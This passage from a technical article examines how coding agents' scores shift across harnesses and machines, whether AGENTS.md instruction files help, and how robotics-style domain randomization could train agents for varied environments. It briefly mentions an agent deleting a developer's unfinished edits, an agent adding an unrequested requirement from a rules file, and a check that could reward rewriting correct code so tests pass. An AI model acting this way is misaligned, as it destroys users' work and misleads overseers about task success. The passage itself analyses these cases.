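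Tests of two other fine-tuned models include a clear example of each problem. Scale-SWE produced malformed calls in both mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI, so it had no valid score in either. Even with valid output in Kimi-CLI, OpenSWE-32B solved only 3.6% of the tasks there, compared with 54.9% in mini-swe-agent.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, found the same two problems when they compared four fine-tuned models with their base models. They built a program that translates messages between a harness and a model, so they could use models that a harness doesn't normally support. The scores are again for SWE-bench Verified.

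| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

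SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode mostly because OpenCode's parser couldn't handle the model's call format, so most attempts contained no call that it could run. A better translator for these calls might fix this without retraining the model. By contrast, the researchers classify Nebius's fall from 49.7% to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent as poorer performance in a less similar harness. SERA's and Nex-N1's requests to Claude Code failed completely until the researchers adjusted the models' context length.

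Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the starting models' scores vary by fewer points, but those models had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B, a starting model, lost 72% of its score, falling from 29.0% to 8.0%, while the fine-tuned Nebius lost 59%. Fine-tuning also usually helped outside OpenHands, where the fine-tuned models beat their starting models in 11 of 12 comparisons (all but SWE-Lego in OpenCode), but it helped much less in some harnesses. Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

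The researchers suspect that models learn a harness's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. To test how much planning matters, they gave a 30-billion-parameter coding model plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised its score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. The plans helped, but a stronger model's plans could help just as much in a familiar harness, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar planning conventions caused the earlier drops.

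The researchers' own training results fit a harness-specific habit better than the transferable skill they describe. After fine-tuning on 576 tasks solved in Claude Code, the coding model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. The two smaller gains, measured on 500 tasks, could be chance.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight configurations

Much larger models can keep most of their performance when the harness changes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its 552-billion-parameter model, gives results for eight configurations of six harnesses. The model and tasks stayed the same, and every run used a Linux container.

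| Configuration | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (the model writes programs that call tools) | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek calls this robust, and the spread is small compared with Orchard's gaps of 30 points or more. It can still affect leaderboard rankings. DeepSeek's headline score of 74.2% on DeepSWE is just ahead of the 74.0% it lists for Claude Opus 5, but the same DeepSeek model scores 69.8% when run in Claude Code.

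According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the robustness is consistent with the variety of environments, tool definitions and interaction formats in the model's synthetic training data. That explanation is plausible, and Orchard's results with mixed data support it. But DeepSeek doesn't compare the model with one trained on less varied data, so the larger size or some other part of the training could be responsible.

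Most of the table also doesn't test unfamiliar harnesses, because DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and Pi, and in its own harness. It doesn't name Codex or mini-swe-agent among the training harnesses, though its list may be incomplete. The model did best on DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, but that harness is similar to the Minimal mode DeepSeek used in training, since both offer only a Bash tool. Codex is a better test, and the model scored about the same there as in OpenCode, which was used in training, so there is no sign of a large penalty for an unfamiliar format.

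The two configurations with only a Bash tool scored highest on both benchmarks. This may be because a single tool is easier to use, or because the model has had more practice with Bash.

### Frontier models and repeated runs

A difference of a few points in an agent's score is hard to interpret because the score also varies between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with the same setup. They tested all seven models on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and four of the models on a larger set of 447 tasks.

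On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the 391 tasks from the larger set that it completed in all three harnesses, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-swe-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code, so if the model depended heavily on Claude Code's conventions, it should have lost more than two points elsewhere.

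Liu and Han also changed Claude Code's tools directly. When they removed either the editing tools or the shell, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks. With so few tasks, a loss of several points could go unnoticed, but a loss as large as those in Orchard's matrix would have been obvious.

Some combinations showed larger effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on the hard tasks, but the gap was less than 2 points on the larger set. In DeepSeek's own DeepSWE results, OpenCode came last and mini-swe-agent first. So a harness that suits a model on one set of tasks may not suit it on another.

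### Which models lose the most

The table compares each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. The largest drops are in models with roughly 30 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain them. The scores are from SWE-bench Verified, except DeepSeek's, which are from DeepSWE. Liu and Han's scores exclude the hardest tasks.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Share of best score lost |
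|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 8.0% | 72% |
| Nex-N1, trained on several formats | 50.8% | 15.6% | 69% |
| Orchard, mini-swe-agent data only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 67% |
| Orchard, OpenHands data only | 53.5% | 28.0% | 48% |
| Orchard, data from both | 64.3% | 45.0% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 74.2% | 65.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 66.6% | 6% |
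| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 2% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about as large as Orchard's model but lost only 6% of its best score, so a small model can be robust to a change of harness. Large drops also occur without narrow fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B, which had none, dropped the most, and Nex-N1, which was trained on several formats, dropped almost as much. Both scored lowest in mini-swe-agent.

Still, in the one experiment that changed only the training harness, the effect was about 32 points. Narrow training data can clearly cause a large drop, even if weak general ability can too. The newer models may have avoided the drop because their developers trained them on more formats or because they are better at following a harness's tool descriptions. None of these studies fine-tuned a frontier model on a single harness, so it isn't known whether a stronger model would be less affected.

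Large models do make some mistakes of this kind. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, one of their teacher models, occasionally called tools that OpenHands doesn't have. They discarded those transcripts before training.

### Harness quality and other conventions

Outside Orchard's matrix, most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of the model's habits from the effect of the harness's quality. Quality can have a very large effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is not evidence about the model's training. In OS-Bench, switching between established Linux harnesses changed scores by about six points, and either quality or habit could account for the difference.

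Extra features in a complete harness seem to matter less for strong models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave agents machine-learning projects with a 24-hour limit. A simple harness matched or beat four elaborate ones with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness did better on average than the simple one, though the difference could be due to chance. The largest improvement came from letting models read files and run code themselves instead of submitting a finished script for the harness to run.

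Changing the harness also tests only some of the conventions that vary between machines. DeepSeek's eight configurations all ran in Linux containers, so a model could do well in every one and still look for `/testbed` on a Windows laptop. Assumptions about tools may also differ from assumptions about the machine, because a harness lists its tools in the prompt. A model that calls the wrong tool is failing to use information it already has, whereas the prompt may not include a laptop's Python version, so the agent has to think to check it.

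## Preparing the machine or describing it to the agent

Most developers can't retrain a model to check the Python version, but they can give the agent a machine like the ones it trained on or describe their current machine to it. Either remedy would have prevented most of the errors on the Windows laptop from the first example.

### Giving the agent a Linux machine

A development container is a container for editing and testing one project. A file in the project, usually `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json`, describes it. For the small settings-file project, this would do:

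```
{
  "image": "mcr.microsoft.com/devcontainers/python:3.12",
  "postCreateCommand": "pip install pytest"
}
```

An editor such as Visual Studio Code starts a container from that image, makes the project folder available inside it and runs the command once. The agent then has Bash, `sed` and the right Python. But the container still uses the laptop's network, so pip would fail again unless somebody also added the proxy's address.

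WSL gives the agent a similar Linux machine without a container. OpenAI's guide *Windows* recommends keeping the repository in the Linux home folder, because working under `/mnt/c` can be slower and cause more trouble with permissions and symbolic links. WSL2 also has its own network, so connecting Claude Code in WSL2 to a code editor in Windows may require a firewall rule or a change to WSL's network mode, according to Anthropic's *Common installation issues*.

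Git Bash is a smaller change, and users disagree about how well it works. One person in *Copilot generates bash commands when I am using powershell on windows* made it the default terminal, turned off Copilot's Terminal Selection tool, and found that Bash commands then worked. The Cursor user in *Long-term Windows terminal issues* said it helped in some areas but didn't fix the problem. Both results are plausible, since Git Bash changes the shell but not the Windows paths or Python installations.

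Cloud agents usually start on Linux machines that still need the project's dependencies installed. GitHub's Copilot agent can find these by trial and error, but GitHub warns that this can be slow and unreliable, and that private packages may be impossible to download. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes the alternative, a file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml` that GitHub Actions runs before the agent starts. The example in GitHub's *Customizing the development environment for Copilot coding agent* copies the repository, installs Node.js 20 and runs `npm ci` to install the project's packages. The file can also start services such as a database, but setup can't take more than 59 minutes.

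Somebody has to write these files, though an agent can do much of the work. When people checked 100 environments that *RepoLaunch*'s verifying agent had approved, only two were incomplete.

Some projects can't run on Linux, but GitHub at first supported only Ubuntu for its Copilot coding agent. It added Windows in February 2026 (GitHub, *Use Copilot coding agent with Windows projects*, 2026). Copilot's built-in firewall doesn't work on Windows, so GitHub recommends Windows only on machines where the customer can control the network. A Windows machine suits these projects better, but the agent must again work with a shell and paths it handles less well.

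| The project needs | On a Linux container, WSL or cloud machine | What a description can add on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone and Mac apps | Xcode doesn't run | The Xcode version and the simulator to use |
| A Windows-only desktop framework | The app doesn't run in Linux, though WSL can start Windows programs | Where the build tools are |
| A circuit board connected by USB | A cloud machine can't reach it; WSL2 needs extra software | The port, such as `COM3` |
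| A package server on a private network | Works only if the machine can join that network | The server's address, but not permission to use it |

### Describing the machine

For the laptop, a useful description would be short:

```
Windows 11, Windows PowerShell 5.1. No && and no sed.
Run Python as "py -3.12". Plain "python" is version 3.8.
pip needs --proxy http://proxy.example.com:8080
```

These lines cover every failure in the example except the search for `/testbed`, which Codex's standard description of the current folder might have prevented. Some harnesses supply such facts automatically. GitHub says Copilot's chat in Windows Terminal adds the active shell's name to each request. The prompt in *EnvPilot* (2026), a repository setup system, tells the agent that it is on Ubuntu, is already root and doesn't need `sudo`, and that interactive commands won't work.

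A description can also tell the agent what to do when something breaks. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Code repaired compatibility problems in old research code without being asked. Codex did so inconsistently and averaged 47.2% accuracy with the same prompt, so the researchers gave it a different one.

Developers supply other facts in instruction files, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent looks for the file when a session starts and keeps its text in the prompt throughout the session. Many harnesses can write a first version with an `/init` command.

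*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. An estimated 72.6% of these instruction sets contained a rule about building, the environment or delivery. In 44 repositories, the web framework Next.js had inserted its own block to correct a learned assumption directly, by warning that the framework may differ from the model's training data.

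An instruction file in the repository is a poor place for facts about one machine, because every developer on the project gets the same file. The Copilot user who had to copy PowerShell instructions into the repository had colleagues on Linux, and committing that file could mislead their agents. Besides the repository file, Claude Code reads a personal file and one that a company's IT department can install on each computer. Anthropic lists these files from broadest to most specific, so project instructions come after personal ones.

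### Do instruction files help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the controlled comparisons of success rates. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two GPT models, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model. The agents were given 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without instruction files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects that had them. Each agent attempted all the tasks with no instruction file and with one it had generated itself. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

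In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three attempts in each condition. The agent got no instructions, the whole `AGENTS.md` in its prompt, or a set of pages it could read when it chose. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes with and without `AGENTS.md`, and measured speed instead of correctness.

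| Comparison with no file | Change in success rate | Change in cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | −0.5 points on SWE-bench, −2 on the new tasks | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | +2.4 points | Cost up about 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code with the full file | 53.3% to 55.6% | No clear change overall |
| Khatri, Codex with the full file | 58.8% to 56.9% | No clear change |
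| Lulla and colleagues, Codex | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |

None of these changes in success is distinguishable from chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones by 4.4 points (*p* = 0.038), but that difference wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made. Khatri's sample was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

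The cost results conflict. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested both, and with GPT-5.2 in Codex, developers' instruction files raised the average cost per task from $0.38 to $0.54. Lulla and colleagues used a closely related model, but their tasks changed at most 100 lines in five files, and they kept only instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. The studies also used different measures. Lulla and colleagues found that their agent wrote less and finished sooner, while its median total token use hardly changed.

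A rules file can also make an agent perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a 278-word rules file cut Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, apparently because one rule led it to add a requirement the tasks didn't include. Three other agents' scores barely changed.

Describing a machine to an agent can still help. All three comparisons of instruction files ran on machines the researchers had prepared, so agents seldom lacked a fact about the environment. Khatri examined four near misses and attributed them to failures of programming skill, such as a faulty optimization, which no fact about the project would have fixed. When Singh and colleagues changed a fact about the machine, performance fell, and telling the agent about the change recovered most of the loss.

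The files also contained much besides environment facts. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, but specific instructions did change agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, but agents also used it more when the files were present than when the researchers removed them.

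Khatri's clearest change in behaviour also came from a practical fact. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average duration fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. There were only a few tasks, so chance could explain the difference, but the agent had no quick way to discover how long the suite took.

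*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that developers had added to Skills, which are instruction files for particular kinds of work, on requests written so that each rule applied. Adding the rule raised compliance by 41 percentage points across 16 open models answering in a single step. The gain came mainly from rules that named a command or path the old file hadn't mentioned. For three agents working in a sandbox, the final result was correct about 10 percentage points more often.

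Harnesses normally load the body of a Skill only when the agent decides it needs it. When Skills were loaded this way, agents kept only about half of the gain in taking the required action. It is therefore better to put the shell and Python version in a file that always loads. A few lines should be enough. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction and found that including every kind didn't reliably improve the code.

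### What one line can reveal

Adding a line that names the shell is also an easy way to investigate a failure. If an agent on Windows keeps starting with Bash commands, the developer can add "The shell is Windows PowerShell 5.1" and repeat the same request in new sessions.

| Result after adding the line | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Bash commands stop | The model lacked the information |
| The first commands are right, then Bash returns | A learned habit |
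| Nothing changes, and the line is in the prompt | A learned habit, or poor knowledge of PowerShell |
| Nothing changes, and the line isn't in the prompt | The harness or its settings |

According to Anthropic's *Debug your config*, when Claude ignores an instruction, the usual reason is that the file containing it didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place or was overridden by another file. Claude Code's `/context` command shows what loaded, so it is a good first check.

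An agent told only that the shell is "PowerShell" may reasonably use `&&`, which is valid in PowerShell 7. `export` or a heredoc is better evidence that an agent is acting out of habit, because no version of PowerShell accepts either one. Cursor's support staff suggested that Wollack add a rule recommending `Copy-Item` instead of `cp` and `Remove-Item` instead of `rm`. But PowerShell on Windows already accepts `cp` and `rm` as aliases, so those examples don't address the syntax that usually fails.

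Comparing one session with the line to one without it would prove little. With 20 of each, a drop from 14 sessions that begin with Bash to 2 would be far too large to be chance, but a drop from 14 to 10 could be chance. A third group with an unrelated line of the same length would also help, because an improvement doesn't always come from a rule's content. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as ones people had selected.

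Describing the machine to the agent can fix some failures. OpenAI's developers saw Codex write PowerShell once the harness named PowerShell as the shell and sent commands to it. In an undated thread, *How are you using the Codex app on Windows?*, a user who often leaves tools off `PATH` found that listing their full locations in an instruction file often fixed the failures. The agent needed that list because training can't teach a model where one person keeps a program.

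Other users gave the agent this information and saw no improvement. In *Always tries Unix commands first*, a user of an early Cursor build had specified PowerShell in the rules file and also told the agent directly. It still tried Unix commands first, then apologized and said it should have used PowerShell. In *Cursor AI Uses Incorrect Command Separator in Agent Mode on PowerShell*, the user had repeatedly told the agent not to use `&&`. If that instruction reached the model, confusion about the PowerShell version can't explain the error. The first report is stronger evidence of habit, because a harness is less likely to drop a direct message than a rules file. Neither report includes the full prompt, and Cursor's own instructions may have conflicted with the user's.

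*Harness-IF* has better evidence that defaults compete with instructions. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, scored 12 models on 256 rules for coding work. They identified many of the rules that went against models' usual behaviour by running tasks with the rule left out. Models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults. The average gap was 5.8 points. Since the second group supplied 52% of the verdicts, the gap between it and the remaining rules was about

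5.8 / 0.48 ≈ 12 points.

Every model showed the gap, although another model judged most of the results and a different judge often disagreed with it. The rules covered much more than shells, and a model's defaults may not come from training in containers. Still, the models followed most of the rules that opposed their defaults, so a habit of writing Bash probably makes an instruction to use another shell less reliable, but not useless.

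This also limits what the one-line test can prove. Even if the line works, it may only suppress the model's strong tendency to write Bash, which could return as the session continues. In McMillan's experiments, summarized in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), compliance declined in longer interactions.

A correct description of the machine can also become wrong during a session. *Agent terminal confusion*, an undated Cursor thread, describes agents that opened another shell, such as a terminal for the statistics language R, and lost track of where they were. Reminders in the user's rules didn't solve this. A file loaded at the start can't record changes the agent makes later, so either the harness has to update the description or the agent has to check.

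## Domain randomization in robotics and its theory

A description of a machine can be missing, wrong or out of date, so an agent also has to be able to work without relying on one. Domain randomization is meant to train this ability by deliberately varying the training environments, so that the learned behaviour also works in new ones. The method comes from robotics, where researchers often train robots in simulators because practice on real hardware is slow and can damage it. But a robot can come to rely on details of the simulator, much as a coding agent can come to rely on `/testbed`.

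### From random textures to a robot hand

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the labelled images came from a simulator and looked nothing like a real laboratory. Each had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. On real photographs, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in the simulator. Using these estimates, a robot arm picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

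In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while randomizing 95 quantities, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction and the time between actions. They then tested the trained controller on a real arm.

| Training | Information about earlier steps | Successes on the real arm |
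|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | None | 0 of 10 |
| Randomized physics | None | 8 of 12 |
| Randomized physics | The last eight states and actions | 14 of 20 |
| Randomized physics | A learned memory | 25 of 28 |

Randomization clearly helped. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the difference between 8 of 12 and 25 of 28 could be chance.

In both experiments, people chose how widely to vary each quantity. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated that choice at OpenAI:

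1. Training starts in one simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, the algorithm sets one quantity, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the simulated hand performs there.
3. If the average result is good enough, the range widens. If it is poor, the range narrows.
4. Training continues on environments drawn from the new ranges.

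The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. With hand-chosen ranges, the real hand reached an average of 2.7 targets. With automatic ranges and the same training time, it reached 13.3, and a much longer run raised this to 32.0. Each average comes from only ten trials. The comparison also favours the automatic method, because the researchers had not adjusted the hand-chosen ranges after modifying the robot. For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand carried them out. The best version completed the equivalent of a full solution in 2 of 10 trials, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

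*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, concludes that randomization makes robots more robust but can also make them overcautious, and that researchers still choose the randomization ranges largely by experiment. Many teams also make the simulator more accurate or train the robot to infer its conditions as it works. These methods work well together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. He and Xu graded 185 claims about various forms of transfer in robot learning and found no independent replication that met their definition.

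### Acting the same everywhere or adapting

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Let *e* be an environment, *p* the distribution from which the designer draws environments, and *L*(π, *e*) the loss when policy π runs in *e*. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the lowest average loss:

π\* = arg min over π of E[*L*(π, *e*)], with *e* drawn from *p*.

The real environment doesn't appear in this formula, so the method works only if *p* represents that environment well enough. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore treats the choice of *p* as a data design problem.

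The best policy also depends on whether the agent can use what has happened so far. Suppose 70% of an agent's training machines have Bash and 30% have PowerShell, and the loss is the number of wasted steps. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Wasted steps in Bash | Wasted steps in PowerShell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes Bash | 0 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Uses only commands that work in both shells | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
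| Identifies the shell, then writes commands for it | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The second policy is robust, but it gives up convenient commands even where they would work. The third adapts to each machine and wastes the fewest steps on average here. If only 5% of the machines had PowerShell, always writing Bash would be the best choice, wasting an average of 0.6 steps, as in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile.

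Akkaya and colleagues found evidence that their policy adapted. In simulation, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the hand slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a small network to predict from that memory whether the cube was larger than average. It was correct more than 80% of the time, even though nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size.

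A coding agent's prompt serves as this kind of memory, but the agent may still fail to use it, as the Cursor agent did when it kept trying heredocs in PowerShell.

### What Chen and colleagues proved

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how much reward a policy can lose by not knowing which environment it is in. It assumes *M* training environments, including the real one. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across them, and that policy can use its whole history. The loss is how much less total reward this policy earns in the real environment than a policy designed for that environment. Over *H* steps, the loss can be at most about *H*.

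If every pair of environments differs clearly in how it responds to at least one action, the gap grows only with a power of log *H*. The agent can find out where it is early on and then act almost perfectly. If some environments are nearly identical, the agent may never identify the right one, but the gap is still at most of the order

*D* √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)),

where *D* limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a run four times as long has a limit only twice as high, so the possible loss per step halves. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order √(*DMH*) in the worst case.

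The proof compares the trained policy with a simple one that tests its surroundings, rules out environments that don't fit, and then acts accordingly, so it doesn't require an analysis of the trained policy's behavior. Suppose the simple policy's gap is at most *C* in every environment. The trained policy has the lowest average gap, so its average is also at most *C*, and its gaps across all *M* environments add up to at most *MC*. No gap can be negative, so its gap in the real environment is also at most *MC*.

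Memory is essential to this argument. A policy without memory can't use the results of its tests, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to *H*. Randomization matters too, because training in a single environment doesn't reward a policy for telling environments apart.

The theorem is more useful for explaining why adaptation can work than for predicting an agent's score. Ten yes-or-no facts about a machine give 1,024 possible environments. With that many, even if *D* = 1 and we ignore the constants and logarithm, a run must last more than about a billion steps before the formula guarantees less than the maximum loss. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also criticizes how fast the limit grows with the number of environments, and proposes using data from the real system to concentrate training on plausible ones. Coding agents should do much better than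 the formula suggests, because they can often check the ten facts separately instead of ruling out 1,024 machines one at a time.

The assumption that an agent can always get back to an earlier situation is a more serious problem. An agent that deletes a developer's unfinished edits, for example, may have no way to recover them. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can again grow in proportion to *H*. The theory therefore provides no guarantee about learning by trial and error on a machine where some actions can't be undone.

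### How randomization fails

Real conditions may fall outside the training range. When Akkaya and colleagues trained their vision network without randomization, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Randomization raised the error in simulation slightly, to 6.5°, but cut the error on real images to 7.8°.

Training needs to come near the real environment often enough, not just include it. When there are infinitely many possible environments, the main term in Chen and colleagues' limit is divided by the probability of drawing one close to the real one, so halving that probability doubles the term. An agent trained on a set with one Windows machine in 10,000 would get very little practice on Windows, even though the set includes it.

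A randomization range can also be too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Wide ranges can make a robot move cautiously even under normal conditions. Similarly, a coding agent trained on too wide a range of environments might run a dozen checks before making a one-line fix.

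Akkaya and colleagues found that, with fixed randomization ranges, policies took longer to learn as the ranges got wider. They suspect that a policy would never learn a hard enough task this way, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful reward. Starting with easy environments and gradually widening the ranges avoids much of this problem.

Training can also vary the wrong things. When Tobin and colleagues left irrelevant objects out of the training images, the average error on real scenes containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, even though the textures and lighting still varied. Peng and colleagues' real arm succeeded in 89% of trials when training randomized everything, 64% when the masses of the arm's parts stayed fixed in training, and 29% when the time between actions stayed fixed. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the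 camera position and table height helped more than varying the background or lighting. Similarly, training a coding agent with many different folder names may not help it understand a proxy error.

Sometimes a failure comes from the system's design rather than from too little variety in training. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) got a four-legged robot to walk without randomizing its physics, although an earlier team had failed to transfer similar motions directly to the same model of robot. They attributed the difference to design choices, including softer motor control and giving the policy an estimate of the body's speed. They argue that randomization alone was not enough with the earlier team's choices. A harness that wraps every Windows command in a macOS program is similar, because no amount of varied training would make those commands run.

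### What could vary for a coding agent

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply domain randomization to language models that call tools. Instead of friction and lighting, they vary the wording of requests and tool descriptions, add confusingly similar tools, attach misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, and make calls fail with errors such as timeouts. They could write the first three kinds of change into stored training examples, but runtime errors need a live environment because the agent must be able to respond to them.

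Varying most facts about a machine also requires a live environment, because a wrong command has to produce a realistic result. The table lists ways to vary these facts in Linux containers.

| Fact | How to vary it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Put the project in a different folder, sometimes with a space in its name | Scripts and Python environments that contain the old path break |
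| User | Run as root, as an ordinary user with `sudo`, or without it | File permissions need adjusting; some installations become impossible |
| Linux distribution | Build the task on Ubuntu, Fedora and Alpine | More images to build, test and store; some compiled packages don't run on Alpine |
| Shell | Start Bash, zsh or PowerShell 7 | Cheap, but PowerShell on Linux lacks Windows paths and programs |
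| Versions | Install several Pythons and change which one `python` starts | Larger images; at least one version must work with the project |
| Missing tools | Remove pytest, `curl` or a compiler | The agent needs a way to replace the tool or work without it |
| Network | Offer a direct connection, a proxy, a local package server or nothing | Open access may let the agent download the published fix |
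| Output format | Add colour codes, turn on a pager or shorten long output | Cheap, but the grader needs the original output |

Changing the user, shell or output format usually takes a few lines in the script that starts the container. Adding a new Linux distribution takes much more work because the project has to build on it. Eight facts with three settings each give 6,561 possible machines per task, but designers don't need to cover every combination because a training run can draw a few at random.

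The timing of changes to the settings also matters. Du and colleagues' training compares each attempt with seven others at the same task. If the eight attempts ran on different machines, some would score well only because their machine made the task easier. Using the same machine for all eight and changing it between tasks avoids that noise.

### Keeping the task solvable

Settings that are harmless separately can make a task impossible when combined. An agent can work around a missing package or a missing network connection, but if both are missing, all eight attempts may fail and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees, which leaves the task unchanged.

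Combinations should also be realistic. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can teach a robot to ignore differences that matter. If a training container reported its operating system as Windows but accepted only Linux commands, an agent could learn to ignore the reported operating system, which is one of the most useful facts it can check.

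The success check has to work on every variant. Repeating Ye and colleagues' six trial runs per task for ten variants of each would take 332,700 runs. It takes less computation to let the agent work on a varied machine, then copy its code changes to the original container and run the tests there. The check stays reliable, but it doesn't measure whether the agent set up its own machine properly. It could reward an agent that used the wrong Python and rewrote correct code to suit it, provided the tests still passed.

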